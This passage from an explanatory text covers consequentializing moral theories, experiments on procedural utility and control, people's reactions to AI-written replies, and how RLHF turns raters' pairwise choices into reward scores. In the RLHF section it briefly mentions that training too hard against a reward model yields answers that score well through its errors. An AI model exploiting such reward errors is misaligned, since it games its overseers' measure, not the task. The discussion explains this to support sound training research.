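Mamou replies to Broome that a decision model represents what matters to the agent, so anyone who lists the outcomes assumes that the list includes everything the agent cares about. Maurice is irrational if he cares only about the three destinations, but not if he also cares about looking like a coward, because then a list of just the destinations is incomplete. He can't claim that both this list and the longer one are complete. We can use decision theory to judge his preferences once the list is fixed, but Mamou wants a separate theory for determining which list is right.

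This keeps the axioms from being empty, but only if we can find out what someone cares about without inferring it from the choices we are trying to judge. Often we can, using the kind of test we used to distinguish the mango guest's possible motives. If Maurice fears looking like a coward, he should be happy to stay at home when nobody will hear about the invitation to the mountains.

### Theories that resist conversion

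The recipe for moral theories doesn't work for every theory, as Campbell Brown has shown, but it seems to, and so it raises a similar worry. Suppose a woman has promised to attend two weddings in different cities at the same hour. On a strict enough theory, she acts wrongly whether she goes to either wedding or stays at home. A converted theory must permit at least one of these options, because in a transitive ranking of three outcomes, at least one has nothing above it.

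Dreier answers that a theory on which no option is permissible isn't plausible, so nobody needs to restate it as a ranking of outcomes. Martin Peterson suggests representing it with a circular ranking, in which every option is worse than some other. Brown denies that a circular ranking could be a consequentialist ranking of outcomes. They disagree about how much structure a ranking must have, and the claim that every theory is a ranking of outcomes has less content each time that requirement is relaxed.

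In *The Consequentializing Argument Against…Consequentializing?*, Hurley argues that even Aristotle's and Kant's theories resist conversion into consequentialist ones, because they also set standards for people's reasons for acting. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a gangster who pays for his coffee. The gangster does what a just person would do, but he doesn't act justly, since he would keep his money if he thought he could get away with it. Kant makes a similar point about a shopkeeper who is honest only out of self-interest.

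If outcomes include only what people do, the gangster and a just customer produce the same outcome, so the converted theory loses a distinction between them that Aristotle and Kant thought fundamental. If outcomes also include the customer's reasons, the best outcome is that someone does the right thing for the right reasons. This recovers the distinction, but Hurley objects that it only restates the original theory with "it happens that" in front.

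A consequentializer could reply that the complaint about the gangster is about his character, not his act. Hurley compares the case to a correct guess, which is a true belief but not knowledge. This is a fact about the belief as well as the believer. The comparison seems fair, at least for acts that affect other people. In the earlier discussion of rights, for example, the worker dismissed because of her religion has a complaint about the dismissal itself. But Dreier might not mind Hurley's conclusion, because he never thought the converted theory was a different theory.

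### Does the converted theory give the right explanation?

Moral theories are also meant to explain why acts are right or wrong. E. F. Carritt and W. D. Ross held that we think broken promises bad only because it is wrong to break them. If they are right, the converted theory has the explanation backwards, since it derives the wrongness from the badness of the outcome. Portmore thinks the opposite, that reasons for acting come from reasons to prefer one way the world could go over another, because people act in order to make the world go a certain way.

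Christopher Howard presses the objection with a harder case, in which the mafia will kill five strangers unless you kill a sixth. Most people who think you must refuse would say you owe it to the sixth person. In a converted theory, you must refuse because you ought to prefer an outcome in which you haven't killed anyone, which sounds like concern for your own innocence. Consequentializers reply that the preference can itself rest on the victim's value. You owe her respect, so you ought to prefer not to use her as a means, and so you may not kill her. This reply puts the victim back into the explanation, but a critic may still ask why the duty of respect can't forbid the killing directly, without relying on a preference.

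Consequentialist theories can also be converted into deontological ones. Suppose Kantians hold that an act is right if it shows proper respect for humanity. If we add the assumption that an act shows proper respect exactly when it produces the most happiness, we get a Kantian theory with all the same verdicts as utilitarianism. Schroeder notes that Hurley has shown how to convert theories in this way. So the fact that a theory can be converted into a consequentialist one can't show that it was really consequentialist all along.

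Sachs calls conversion a double-edged sword for a related reason. Once Portmore has found a ranking that matches the verdicts of a theory of duty, defenders of that theory can adopt the ranking too. They can then agree that people are always permitted to bring about the outcome they have most reason to prefer, so their theory has whatever made consequentialism attractive. Portmore answers that consequentialism also includes the claim that acts are right or wrong because of the agent's reasons for preferring their outcomes. Defenders of a theory of duty can't accept that claim without giving up their own account of why acts are wrong.

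Portmore also does not apply the recipe mechanically. He asks separately what a person ought to prefer and what she ought to do, then revises both answers until they fit. Suppose that a theory requires a mother to turn her daughter in to the police, but we think she ought to prefer that her daughter stay free. The recipe would rank the arrest higher. Portmore has to change his mind about either the preference or the duty, and if he changes his mind about the duty, his theory no longer matches the original. He avoids an empty theory by accepting that some preferences are mistaken in themselves, much as Broome recommended.

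### When both sides agree on every verdict

Suppose that two people agree about what anyone should do in every possible situation, but one gives a theory of duties and the other a ranking of outcomes. Dreier thinks they have nothing left to disagree about. In his view, the two theories differ only in notation, like 100 degrees Celsius and 212 degrees Fahrenheit, because we have no idea of a good outcome apart from the idea of what to choose. Portmore thinks that converting a theory of duties into a ranking of outcomes makes it more attractive. Schroeder points out that he and Dreier can't both be right, because a change of notation can't make a theory more attractive.

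Schroeder gives an example in which "good" means something different from "to be chosen". Nozick sketched a theory on which we should maximise the happiness of all living beings, but may never sacrifice a human being for the benefit of others. Happiness comes in degrees, and more for one creature can make up for less for another. The rule against sacrificing human beings only sorts acts into permitted and forbidden. This difference gives someone who holds the theory a reason to call only happiness good, and to say that an act can be wrong even though its outcome is better.

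One of Schroeder's examples of such an act is a doctor who secretly vaccinates children against their parents' wishes. In a single ranking, the vaccination sits just below the permissible options, next to giving slightly too little to charity. But the doctor may owe the parents an apology even though their children are better off, while nobody owes them an apology for a small donation. To explain the difference, we have to consider separately the two considerations that the ranking combined.

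People who agree on how all the outcomes rank may still disagree about what to do. In an example of Frank Jackson's, wonderful things will happen if he raises both arms, dreadful things if he raises only the left, and nothing much if he raises neither. He can raise both, but he knows that if he raises the left, he won't raise the right. Some philosophers conclude that he ought not to raise his left arm, because dreadful things would follow. Others think he ought to, because raising it is part of raising both, which is the best thing he could do.

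Risk raises a more practical problem, because people who agree about how to rank outcomes that are certain may still disagree about gambles. Seth Lazar converts a theory of duties into a ranking so that he can use decision theory when the facts are uncertain. This requires putting numbers on how bad acts are, and Abe's case shows how much the choice of numbers matters. If breaking a promise is infinitely bad, an act with a 1% chance of breaking one is as bad as an act with a 99% chance. If it is only finitely bad, Abe should break his promise once enough other promises are at stake. Schroeder adds that some Kantians would reject the question, because they judge the principle a person acts on, which she knows even when she doesn't know what will happen.

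Finally, the format people choose affects what they leave out. Cost-effectiveness analysis compares health programmes by how much health they produce for the money. Analysts could include a concern for who gets the health, and many economists agree that it matters, but analysts seldom go beyond the simplest version, which only adds up the total. Schroeder cites Christopher Murray's 1996 work on the disability-adjusted life year, a standard measure of the burden of disease. Murray proposed adjusting the measure only for values on which people broadly agreed after deliberation. He reported much evidence that most people care how health is distributed, but he judged the evidence too conflicting and left distribution out. According to Schroeder, officials often rely on such analyses without fully realising what the analyses omit.

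## Do people care about procedure and treatment when outcomes are equal?

Procedural utility is economists' term for the satisfaction people get from how a result comes about, rather than from the result itself. *Introducing Procedural Utility* (Frey, Benz and Stutzer, 2003) traces it to three psychological needs: to direct one's own life, to feel capable, and to be respected by others. A procedure that gives an employee a say can meet these needs even if the decision goes against her.

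Sceptics could use the redescriptions discussed above to call this satisfaction another outcome. Frey and colleagues don't object to calling it that, but they point out that in practice economists mostly count money in their models. They compare procedural utility to transaction costs, such as the cost of negotiating a deal. These were always costs, but economists could explain more once they treated them as a separate category.

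Much of the evidence for procedural utility doesn't hold outcomes fixed. In one survey, 82% of respondents thought it unfair for a shop to raise the price of snow shovels the morning after a storm. Frey and colleagues interpret this as resentment at exploitation, but customers would also pay more. In another study they cite, people in real lawsuits decided whether to accept a court-ordered award or go to trial. Their decisions depended more on how fair they thought the procedure had been than on how good the award was. But a litigant may call a hearing fair because it went her way, or accept the award because a fair hearing suggests that a trial would end similarly.

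As with Maria's refund, a better test keeps the result the same and rules out hidden benefits, because people may expect a procedure to bring them something later or believe it improves their chances now.

### One offer and four alternatives

In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to split a sum of money, and a responder accepts or rejects the split. If she rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero.

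Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, varied what else the proposer could have offered. One possible split always gave 8 points to the proposer and 2 to the responder, and the alternative changed from game to game:

| Alternative to the 8/2 split | Responders who rejected 8/2 |
|---|---|
| 5/5 | 44% |
| 2/8 | 27% |
| None | 18% |
| 10/0 | 9% |

There were 45 responders, according to Falk (2002), in *Fairness and Reciprocity*, so these percentages represent 20, 12, 8 and 4 people.

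Responders rejected an 8/2 split five times as often when the proposer could have offered an equal split as when his only alternative was to keep everything. In all four games, a responder who accepted 8/2 got 2 points and one who rejected it got nothing. If people ranked only the final split, the rejection rate would have been the same in every game, even if they strongly disliked inequality.

This experiment excludes reputation better than it excludes Sen's other three reasons for leaving the last mango. The players were anonymous and didn't meet again, so responders gained nothing by seeming tough. Some economists reply that people bring habits from ordinary life, where standing up to a greedy partner brings benefits later. But participants distinguish between one-off and repeated dealings. In experiments with employers and workers, workers put in more effort if they will stay with the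 same employer. Habit may still explain where the dislike of unfair offers comes from, but a person who gives up money to reject one, knowing that she won't benefit later, isn't doing so as a means to something else.

A responder might also reject 8/2 to close the gap between herself and the proposer, since rejection leaves both with nothing. In another experiment, rejection instead took 2 points from each player, turning 8/2 into 6/0, so the gap was six points whether she accepted or rejected. When the proposer could have offered an equal split, 56% rejected 8/2 under the usual rule and 19% under the new one. Closing the gap was therefore an important motive, but some people gave up their 2 points to punish the proposer even though they stayed just as far behind.

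Responders may have objected to the proposer's character rather than to how he made his decision. Passing over an equal split is a sign of greed, much as the visitor learned something about his host from the offer of heroin with tea. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but under either one, responders cared about more than the split itself.

Falk and Fischbacher (2006), in *A theory of reciprocity*, found a similar pattern when people judged imagined offers and had nothing to gain. They asked 111 students in Zurich to rate the kindness of different splits of 10 francs on a scale from −100 to 100. An offer of 2 francs scored −72 when the other person could have chosen any split, −32 when it was the only possibility, and −9 when the only alternatives were smaller offers. Students also rated a generous offer as less kind when it was forced. An offer of 8 francs scored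 62 when any split was possible and 41 when there was no alternative.

### Offers made by chance

*When Social Outcomes Aren't Fair* (Blount, 1995) compared ultimatum offers from three sources: the proposer, a neutral third person and a random draw by a computer. Responders were willing to accept much lower offers from the computer than from the proposer, although some still rejected very low ones. The lowest offer they would accept from the third person was not significantly lower than the lowest they would accept from the proposer. This is hard to explain if responders were punishing greed, because the third person had nothing to gain.

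The design may explain part of the puzzle. In two of the three conditions, participants made decisions as both proposer and responder before learning which role they would play. In the third, the experimenters made up the offers, but participants believed they came from real proposers. Theo Offerman later ran an experiment without these problems and found that people were 67% more likely to reduce another player's earnings when that player had made a harmful choice than when a computer had made the same choice.

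Falk describes an experiment with 112 people that tested both rewards and punishments. Each player started with 12 points. The first player could take up to 6 points from the second, or give her up to 6, which the experimenter tripled. The second player could then return points as a reward, or pay to reduce the first player's income by three points for each point she spent. In one version, people chose the first move. In the other, a random device chose it, with the same probabilities as the human choices, and the second player knew this. Second players rewarded and punished the same first moves much less strongly when the device chose them.

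Another experiment varied the cash value of the players' chips and what the players knew about it. In one version, they divided 100 chips that were worth three times as much to the proposer as to the responder, so splitting the money equally meant giving the responder 75 chips. Responders rejected unequal splits of the money far more often when they knew that the proposer was aware of the difference in value.

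Falk and Fischbacher built a model in which people care about both the split and the intention behind it. Suppose the total is 1 and the proposer offers a share c of less than half. The responder weighs the money she gains by accepting, c, against the satisfaction of punishing him. This satisfaction is the product of four factors:

- **The strength of her wish to repay good and bad treatment:** ρ.
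- **How intentional the offer was:** θ, which is 1 if the proposer could have offered more and may be lower if he couldn't.
- **The inequality he expected:** p(1 − 2c), where p is the probability that she accepts.
- **What he loses if she rejects:** 1 − c.

If she sometimes accepts and sometimes rejects, the two sides must balance:

c = θρ · p(1 − 2c) · (1 − c), so p = c / [θρ(1 − 2c)(1 − c)].

If the formula gives more than 1, she always accepts. With c = 0.2 and ρ = 1, she accepts a deliberate offer with probability 0.2 / (0.6 × 0.8), or about 42%. If θ falls to 0.5 for a random offer, the probability rises to 83%. A responder whose θ is always 1 cares only about the split, and one whose θ falls to 0 for random offers accepts all of them. Most of the evidence lies between these extremes.

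People may react more to deliberate harm than to deliberate kindness. Gary Charness compared wages set by an employer with wages set at random. Workers with high wages put in about the same effort either way, but workers with low wages put in less effort when the employer had chosen the wage.

### Being heard after the decision

In 1990, the psychologists Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested whether people value being heard when it can't affect the decision. An experimenter set a work target for 179 students. Some could express their views beforehand, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Students who spoke beforehand gave the highest fairness ratings, but those who spoke afterwards still rated the procedure as fairer than those who never spoke did. Feeling in control explained only part of this difference.

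The students who spoke afterwards could not have hoped to change the target, which would have been the most obvious benefit of speaking. They may still have taken the invitation to speak as a sign of better treatment to come. Their ratings also complicate the earlier example of the manager who listens to an employee after signing her dismissal letter. A late hearing does not give the employee what she wanted, but she may prefer it to no hearing at all if nobody pretends that the decision is still open.

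Benz and Stutzer (2003), in *Do Workers Enjoy Procedural Utility?*, looked for a similar effect in a 1998 survey of 22,622 British employees. They compared workers with similar pay, jobs, education and other characteristics. About 6% said managers frequently asked for their views on pay. These employees were 8.4 percentage points more likely to be one point more satisfied with their pay on a five-point scale. Raising hourly pay from about £5.20 to £8.60 had a smaller effect, of 5.5 percentage points.

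Employees whose managers consult them may just have better managers. The effect shrank by about a third when Benz and Stutzer took general relations with managers into account, and by about another third when they added consultation on other subjects, such as staffing and safety. The remaining effect was still statistically significant. Including satisfaction with other parts of the job, which should capture a naturally cheerful temperament, made little further difference. The survey can't rule out that managers who ask about pay also give larger rises later.

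Benz and Stutzer expected consultation to matter most to workers who earned less than similar colleagues, because it might offer them some consolation. They found no such pattern, and the data pointed slightly in the opposite direction.

Comparing Swiss citizens with foreign residents is another way to separate participation from its results. Switzerland's cantons, or regional states, differ in how far citizens can decide laws by referendum. Foreign residents live under the same laws but generally can't vote on them. Using surveys of more than 6,000 residents, Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer found that people were more satisfied with their lives in cantons with more direct democracy, and that the difference was about three times as large for citizens as for foreigners.

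Comparing citizens with their foreign neighbours rules out differences between cantons that affect both groups equally, such as scenery or a strong local economy. If the laws also benefited both groups equally, about two thirds of the citizens' gain would come from the right to take part. But citizens can vote for laws that suit them better than they suit foreigners, so some of the extra gain could still come from outcomes.

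### Paying to keep control

Giving up money for control is better evidence of a preference than calling a procedure fair. *Procedural and economic utilities in consequentialist choice* (DeCaro, DeCaro and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment by Lauren Leotti and Mauricio Delgado in which one box led straight to a payment and another led to a further choice between two boxes. Both routes paid the same, yet 64% of participants preferred the one with the extra choice. But they didn't know the odds, so some may have believed that choosing would help them find a better box.

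Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, developed a way to exclude such beliefs. Participants could make a business decision themselves or delegate it to an agent. They stated the minimum effort they required from the agent before delegating. At that level of effort, a participant should be roughly indifferent between keeping control and delegating. Each option amounts to a lottery over money for the participant and the agent.

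The same participants later put a value on both lotteries with no decision attached. If they had wanted control only for the money, they would have valued the two lotteries equally. On average, they valued the delegation lottery about 17% more, so they had been willing to give up roughly that much to stay in control.

This design is unusually good at ruling out hidden benefits, because the later lotteries have the same payments and probabilities as the original options. But it doesn't show why people value control. They may enjoy making decisions, or they may dislike having another person interfere with their income.

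In *The Control Premium* (2014), David Owens, Zachary Grossman and Ryan Fackler had participants choose whether to bet on themselves or on a partner to answer a quiz question correctly. Participants also estimated each person's chance of success. Based on these estimates, they would have maximized their expected earnings by betting on themselves in 56% of the decisions. They did so in 65%, and the average participant gave up between 8% and 15% of expected earnings to keep control.

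Overconfidence does not explain this result if people reported their beliefs honestly, because the calculation already uses those beliefs. But some participants may have enjoyed winning through their own knowledge, which differs from wanting control over a decision. For example, a person might happily bet on her own quiz answer and still let a partner choose between two boxes.

### When the decision or reply comes from a machine

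In Blount's experiment, a computer drew offers at random, but computers can now screen job applications and answer people in distress. Researchers can therefore keep the decision or the text the same and change whether people think a person or a computer produced it.

In ten studies reported in *Thumbs Up or Down* (2022), Gizem Yalcin and colleagues compared how people reacted when a person or an algorithm decided on their applications. People were less pleased by an acceptance from an algorithm than by one from a person, but the difference was smaller for rejections. The researchers argued that applicants find it easier to credit an acceptance to their own qualities when a person grants it. On this account, applicants care who decides partly because it affects what they can conclude about themselves.

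When people choose who will decide, they may also expect different results. In an online experiment by Marie-Pierre Dargnies, Rustamdjan Hakimov and Dorothea Kübler, workers chose whether a person or an algorithm would decide which of two workers to hire. They chose the person more often, but more of them chose the algorithm when they knew that it didn't use gender to predict performance. So some of the initial resistance seems to have been about how the algorithm decided, or about the workers' own chances, rather than about machines as such.

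Rubin and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, studied supportive messages in nine experiments with 6,282 participants. Participants described emotional situations and received AI-written replies labelled as coming from either a person or an AI. They rated the replies labelled as human more empathetic and supportive, and felt better after reading them. Ratings fell when participants suspected the person had used AI to help write the reply. The label mattered most when a reply expressed shared feelings or care.

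AI wrote the replies under both labels, so better human writing can't explain the difference. A reader might value a human reply instrumentally, because she hopes the person will help again later. She may also value the fact that somebody took the trouble to think about her. Nobody had done so in these experiments, so the participants who saw the human label were pleased about something that hadn't happened.

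In an earlier study, *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (2024), Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak separated the effect of a message's wording from the effect of being told who wrote it. They reported that AI-written messages made people feel more heard than human-written ones, but that people felt less heard when they believed a message came from AI. So someone who knows that AI wrote a message can benefit from its wording and still mind that AI wrote it.

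People seem to mind AI authorship less when the message is for someone else. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova et al., 2025), 556 participants judged replies to other people's experiences and preferred the AI replies even when they knew who had written each one. This doesn't contradict Rubin and colleagues, because the AI and human replies had different wording and the judges weren't the ones seeking support. They could judge whether a reply sounded caring without having the recipient's personal interest in whether anyone cares about her.

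People could oppose letting AI make decisions that affect everyone, such as which laws to pass, for instrumental or non-instrumental reasons. Someone who fears that AI would make bad decisions, or that people could never take the power back, is worried about results. Someone else might object even if the AI passed the same laws an elected parliament would have passed, much as Nora objected to a rigged election that produced the right winner. How much people mind AI being in control may also vary by task. Most passengers in a self-driving car probably just want to arrive safely, whereas many citizens also want a say in how they are governed.

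### How much people will give up

Rejecting 2 points out of 10 costs a responder little, but experiments with larger sums found only slightly fewer rejections of unfair offers. In Slovakia, a tenfold increase in the stakes made responders slightly less likely to reject offers after they had gained some experience. In Indonesia, where participants could earn the equivalent of three months' income, rejections also fell slightly.

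People may accept a worse outcome in exchange for a say in it. Tom Tyler asked retirees to choose between two hypothetical investment plans. One offered average returns and a chance to discuss their needs and concerns with an adviser, while the other offered above-average returns without the discussion. Sixty-two percent chose the first plan. But they may have expected the discussion to produce a plan that suited them better, and no real money was at stake.

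DeCaro and colleagues tested how quickly this willingness disappears as the cost rises. In their second experiment, 108 students played a card game under two simulated managers. One let them choose which deck to draw from, and the other gave orders such as "Always do as I say." The students then imagined playing again and chose between job offers from the two managers, with the final payment fixed in advance:

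| Extra pay from the manager who gave orders | Students who chose the manager who gave them freedom |
|---|---|
| $1 | 64% |
| $2 | 36% |
| $8 | 7% |

With payments fixed, freedom could not help students earn more, but the managers also differed in how politely they spoke. In the researchers' first experiment, with 79 students, a computer sometimes made the choice at random instead. When it did, satisfaction with the results mostly did not differ significantly from satisfaction under either manager. Some of the apparent demand for freedom may therefore have been a demand for politeness.

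Freedom also mattered less when the results were bad. In the first experiment, students rated gains at 7.1 out of 9 when they had chosen for themselves and 6.6 when they had followed orders. They rated losses at 2.4 and 2.3, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the second experiment, where students knew that $5 was the typical payment, 38% chose freedom when both job offers were above that amount and 30% did when both were below it. DeCaro and colleagues suggest that the threat of a loss draws attention to the money and away from the procedure.

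People may also care about fairness but sacrifice nothing for it because doing so would not make the outcome fairer. Falk and Fischbacher consider a market in which several proposers compete for one responder, who can accept only the highest offer. If one proposer refuses to offer more than half because she wants a fair split, a rival can offer slightly more and get the deal. The first proposer then earns nothing, and the split is no fairer. Their model predicts that competition will drive offers up until the responder gets everything, even if all the proposers care about fairness, and experiments largely confirm this.

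## What does a rater rank when comparing two AI answers?

A rater usually sees a prompt, such as a user's question, and two completions, which are the model's replies. She picks the one she prefers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on many thousands of such choices.

A model that has learned only to continue text is a poor assistant. Lambert gave one of them, Llama 3.1 405B Base, the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush and then ran on through the governor of Florida, internet gambling and the rights of plant breeders. Developers therefore train the model on example answers first. RLHF then takes four steps:

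1. The model writes two completions, A and B, for the same prompt.
2. A rater picks the one she prefers.
3. Developers fit a reward model to many such choices. It takes a prompt and a completion and returns a score.
4. They train the language model to write completions that score well.

Training InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose methods OpenAI reused for ChatGPT, took roughly 10,000 example answers, comparisons of answers to 33,000 prompts, and 31,000 prompts for the last step.

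### How choices become scores

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry formula. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two completions, the chance that a rater prefers A is

P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If A scores 1 point more than B, the chance that the rater prefers A is 1 / (1 + 0.37), or 73%. It is 50% when the scores are equal, 88% for a gap of 2 and 95% for a gap of 3.

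Nobody observes the scores, so developers estimate them from raters' choices. For each comparison, they compute a loss of −ln P, where P is the probability the reward model assigned to the rater's choice. If the model scores A 1 point higher than B, the loss is 0.31 when the rater picks A and 1.31 when she picks B. Developers adjust the model to minimize the average loss. If raters pick A over B 73 times in 100, the score gap that minimizes the average loss is ln(73/27), or about 1.

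Only the gaps between scores matter, because adding 10 to every score doesn't change the predictions. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility scale, derived from lotteries, also has an arbitrary zero, but its gaps show what risks a person would take. A gap between Bradley-Terry scores measures how reliably raters choose one answer over another, which can be very different from how much they care. Almost every rater will prefer an answer without a spelling mistake to the same answer with one, so the gap is large even though the mistake hardly matters to anyone.

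Using scores also assumes that raters' choices follow a consistent order. If A beats B by 1 point and B beats C by 1 point, A beats C by 2 points, so raters should choose A over C 88% of the time. If most raters preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores could reproduce their choices.

### Training against the scores

In the last step, developers look for the policy π (the model's probabilities of writing each possible completion) that makes the following as large as possible:

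average score of the completions that π writes − β · D(π, π₀).

Here π₀ is the model before this step, and D, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities have drifted from the old ones. The number β sets the weight of the penalty for drift. Developers include this penalty because the reward model only estimates what raters like, and training a language model too hard to raise its scores can produce answers that score well because of errors in the estimate.

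Suppose the original model writes A and B equally often, and A scores 1 point more. Without the penalty, the best policy is to write A every time. With the penalty, the best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. This policy writes A 73% of the time if β is 1, and 88% of the time if β is 0.5.

### From clips of behaviour to whole answers

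The first people to train AI systems in this way judged behaviour rather than text. In a method called TAMER, people scored an agent's actions as it worked. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues instead had people compare short clips of agents playing Atari games, and fitted a reward model to the raters' choices while the agents continued training. Each clip showed part of a trajectory, the sequence of situations and actions in an agent's play, so the rater could see what the agent did and some of the results.

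Researchers began to apply the method to language models in 2019, and later used it for summaries, instructions and conversation. Raters then compared whole completions, each paired with its prompt. Lambert explains that in the standard set-up this pair is a complete episode. The next prompt comes from a dataset and doesn't depend on what the model has just written. A clip of an Atari game might show the agent losing a life because of an earlier move, but a completion doesn't show what the reader did with it.

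Laboratories now collect several kinds of judgement. Most often, professional raters compare two replies on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Some early projects used eight levels, but the developers reduced each rating to a choice between A and B before fitting the reward model, which discarded the strength of the rater's preference. Chat services also ask ordinary users to choose between two replies or to give one reply a thumbs up or down. In longer conversations, raters usually judge only the last reply. For mathematics and similar work, some developers collect a verdict on every step of the reasoning.

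Other AI models, rather than people, now make many of the comparisons. Lambert reports that the balance between human and AI feedback in the latest models is unknown, and that no developer of an open model has released all its human preference data together with the methods used to collect it.

### Three ways to prefer an answer

Suppose Leila tells a chatbot that she has just failed her driving test for the third time, and asks what she is doing wrong. Answer A lists the ten most common faults, with a tip for each. Answer B says that a third failure must be discouraging and asks what the examiner wrote on her report. A rater could compare them in at least three ways:

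| What the rater compares | What she asks herself | Likely choice |
|---|---|---|
| Two texts | Which is more accurate, complete and clear? | A |
| Two things to say to Leila | Which is the better way to speak to someone in her position? | B |
| Two means to an end | Which makes her more likely to pass next time? | B if she will answer the question, A if she won't |

We can tell these apart by changing one fact at a time. If the two answers were drafts for a driving school's website, a rater who compares them as texts would still choose A, while one who chose B out of consideration for Leila would no longer have that reason. If we instead tell the raters that Leila never replies to questions, a rater who cares about whether she passes will switch to A, but one who cares about how the chatbot speaks to her may well stay with B.

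In practice, a rater's choice records none of this. The reward model can learn that sympathy scores well after an upset message, because the message is part of its input. But if two people type the same words and only one of them will answer a question, the model has to give B the same score for both.

### What the instructions ask for

Instructions to raters tend to mix these ways of judging. A five-point scale in Lambert's book gives the top mark to a reply that is "correct, clear, and notably helpful". A rater can check whether a text is correct and clear without thinking about the person who asked, but to judge whether it is helpful, she has to consider whom it might help and with what.

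Other instructions ask raters to choose the reply that is more helpful, harmless and honest. Harmlessness depends mostly on the reply's consequences, while honesty is partly about how the chatbot treats the user. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that raters have a lot of freedom in interpreting such principles and often interpret them differently.

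In some studies, people changed their answers because they believed they were teaching a machine, sometimes overriding their own judgement to instil a norm. A rater might like the more sympathetic answer better but choose the other because she thinks a chatbot shouldn't talk as if it felt sorry for anyone. She is then choosing between two ways for future chatbots to behave, with the two replies as examples.

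### Ranking results or ranking decisions

Researchers have studied a similar ambiguity more precisely with clips of behaviour. Suppose one clip shows an agent taking a gamble that returns 18 or 0 with equal probability, for an average of 9, and this time it returns 0. In the other clip, the agent takes a safe option that always returns 5. Someone who judges the results will prefer the safe clip, but someone who judges the decisions may prefer the gamble because its average return is higher.

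Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give a formula for each view. Most RLHF research assumes that people compare partial returns. The partial return of a clip is the sum of the rewards within it, Σ rₜ, and the gap between two clips' partial returns goes into the same formula as before:

P(clip 1 over clip 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(return₁ − return₂)).

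Knox and colleagues propose that people compare regret instead, meaning how much the agent's decisions fell short of the best ones available. Let V*(s) be the total reward an agent can expect from situation s if it acts as well as possible from then on. Let Q*(s, a) be the total it can expect if it takes action a first and acts as well as possible afterwards. Then

regret = Σ [V*(sₜ) − Q*(sₜ, aₜ)], summing over the steps of the clip, and

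P(clip 1 over clip 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(regret₂ − regret₁)).

In our case, the best available decision is to gamble, so V* is 9:

| | Gamble that paid 0 | Safe option that paid 5 | Predicted preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 0 | 5 | Safe clip, 1 / (1 + e^−5) ≈ 99% |
| Regret | 9 − 9 = 0 | 9 − 5 = 4 | Gamble, 1 / (1 + e^−4) ≈ 98% |

So a rater ranks results under partial return and decisions under regret, which affects what an agent can learn from her. Suppose the gamble's prize were 8 instead of 18, making the safe option the better choice. A person who always preferred the higher partial return would still rank the clips in the same order: a winning gamble, then the safe option, then a losing gamble. The agent couldn't learn from her choices whether to gamble. Knox and colleagues compare this with the problem that von Neumann and Morgenstern solved by having people rank lotteries.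 If raters sometimes choose the lower return, and do so more often when the gap is small, the agent can infer the size of the gap from how often they make this mistake.

A rater can rank by regret only if she can recognise a good decision. In a game she barely understands, she may have little to judge by except the result.

### Do people forgive bad luck?

Partial return also ignores what happens after a clip ends. In another example from Knox and colleagues, one car speeds towards a brick wall, but the clip ends before it crashes. A second car starts in a similar position and escapes with a scrape. The first clip contains no damage, so its partial return is higher, although most people would surely prefer the second.

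To test the two models, Knox and colleagues had people compare clips of a delivery van moving around a grid. The van gained 50 points for reaching its destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and lost a point or two on most moves. Participants learned these rules before they saw the clips. The final data contained 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The average loss per comparison was 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret, compared with 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to a typical probability of about 54%, 57% and 50%, respectively, for the choices people actually made. Regret therefore predicted the choices better than partial return, but neither model predicted them well.

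The experiment shows that people care where a clip leads, but it doesn't show whether they forgive bad luck, because the van's movements involved no luck. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe another model that would fit the van data equally well. It adds a clip's rewards to the value of the situation at the end and subtracts the value of the situation at the start. A person who judges this way looks at results, including the prospects at the end of the clip. She would prefer the car that escapes the wall, as regret predicts. But she would prefer the safe clip to the losing gamble, because the safe clip scores 5 + 0 − 9 = −4 and the gamble scores 0 + 0 − 9 = −9.

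Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge by either decisions or results, depending on their training and on how the researcher asks. That seems right. A football fan can say that her team deserved to win and also that she would rather have had the lucky goal.

### Scoring one reply in a conversation

With a chatbot, each reply is an action, and the user's next message is part of the situation that follows. Suppose answer A is worth 3 to Leila and ends the conversation. Answer B is worth 1 on its own, but it leads her to describe her mistakes, and the next reply is then worth 5. If raters judge each reply by its own value, A leads by 2 points, and the formula gives it an 88% chance of winning. The best decision is worth 1 + 5 = 6 in total, so A has a regret of 3 and B has none. If raters judge by regret, the formula therefore gives B a 95% chance.

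Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) point out in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* that developers trained ChatGPT and similar systems as if every conversation ended after the next reply. This is odd for systems that hold long conversations, and Knox and colleagues found no explanation for it. But they argue that it makes sense if raters already take the rest of the conversation into account. A reply's score then measures how good a decision it was, and a chatbot that always gives the highest-scoring reply will also do best over the whole conversation. If raters judge only the reply in front of them, the same training will teach the chatbot to give Leila the list.

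The calculations are identical in both cases, so developers can't tell from the training procedure which case applies. They would have to find out what raters had in mind. Knox and colleagues favour the regret interpretation partly because it fitted the van data better, but people may not judge replies the way they judge a van's route.

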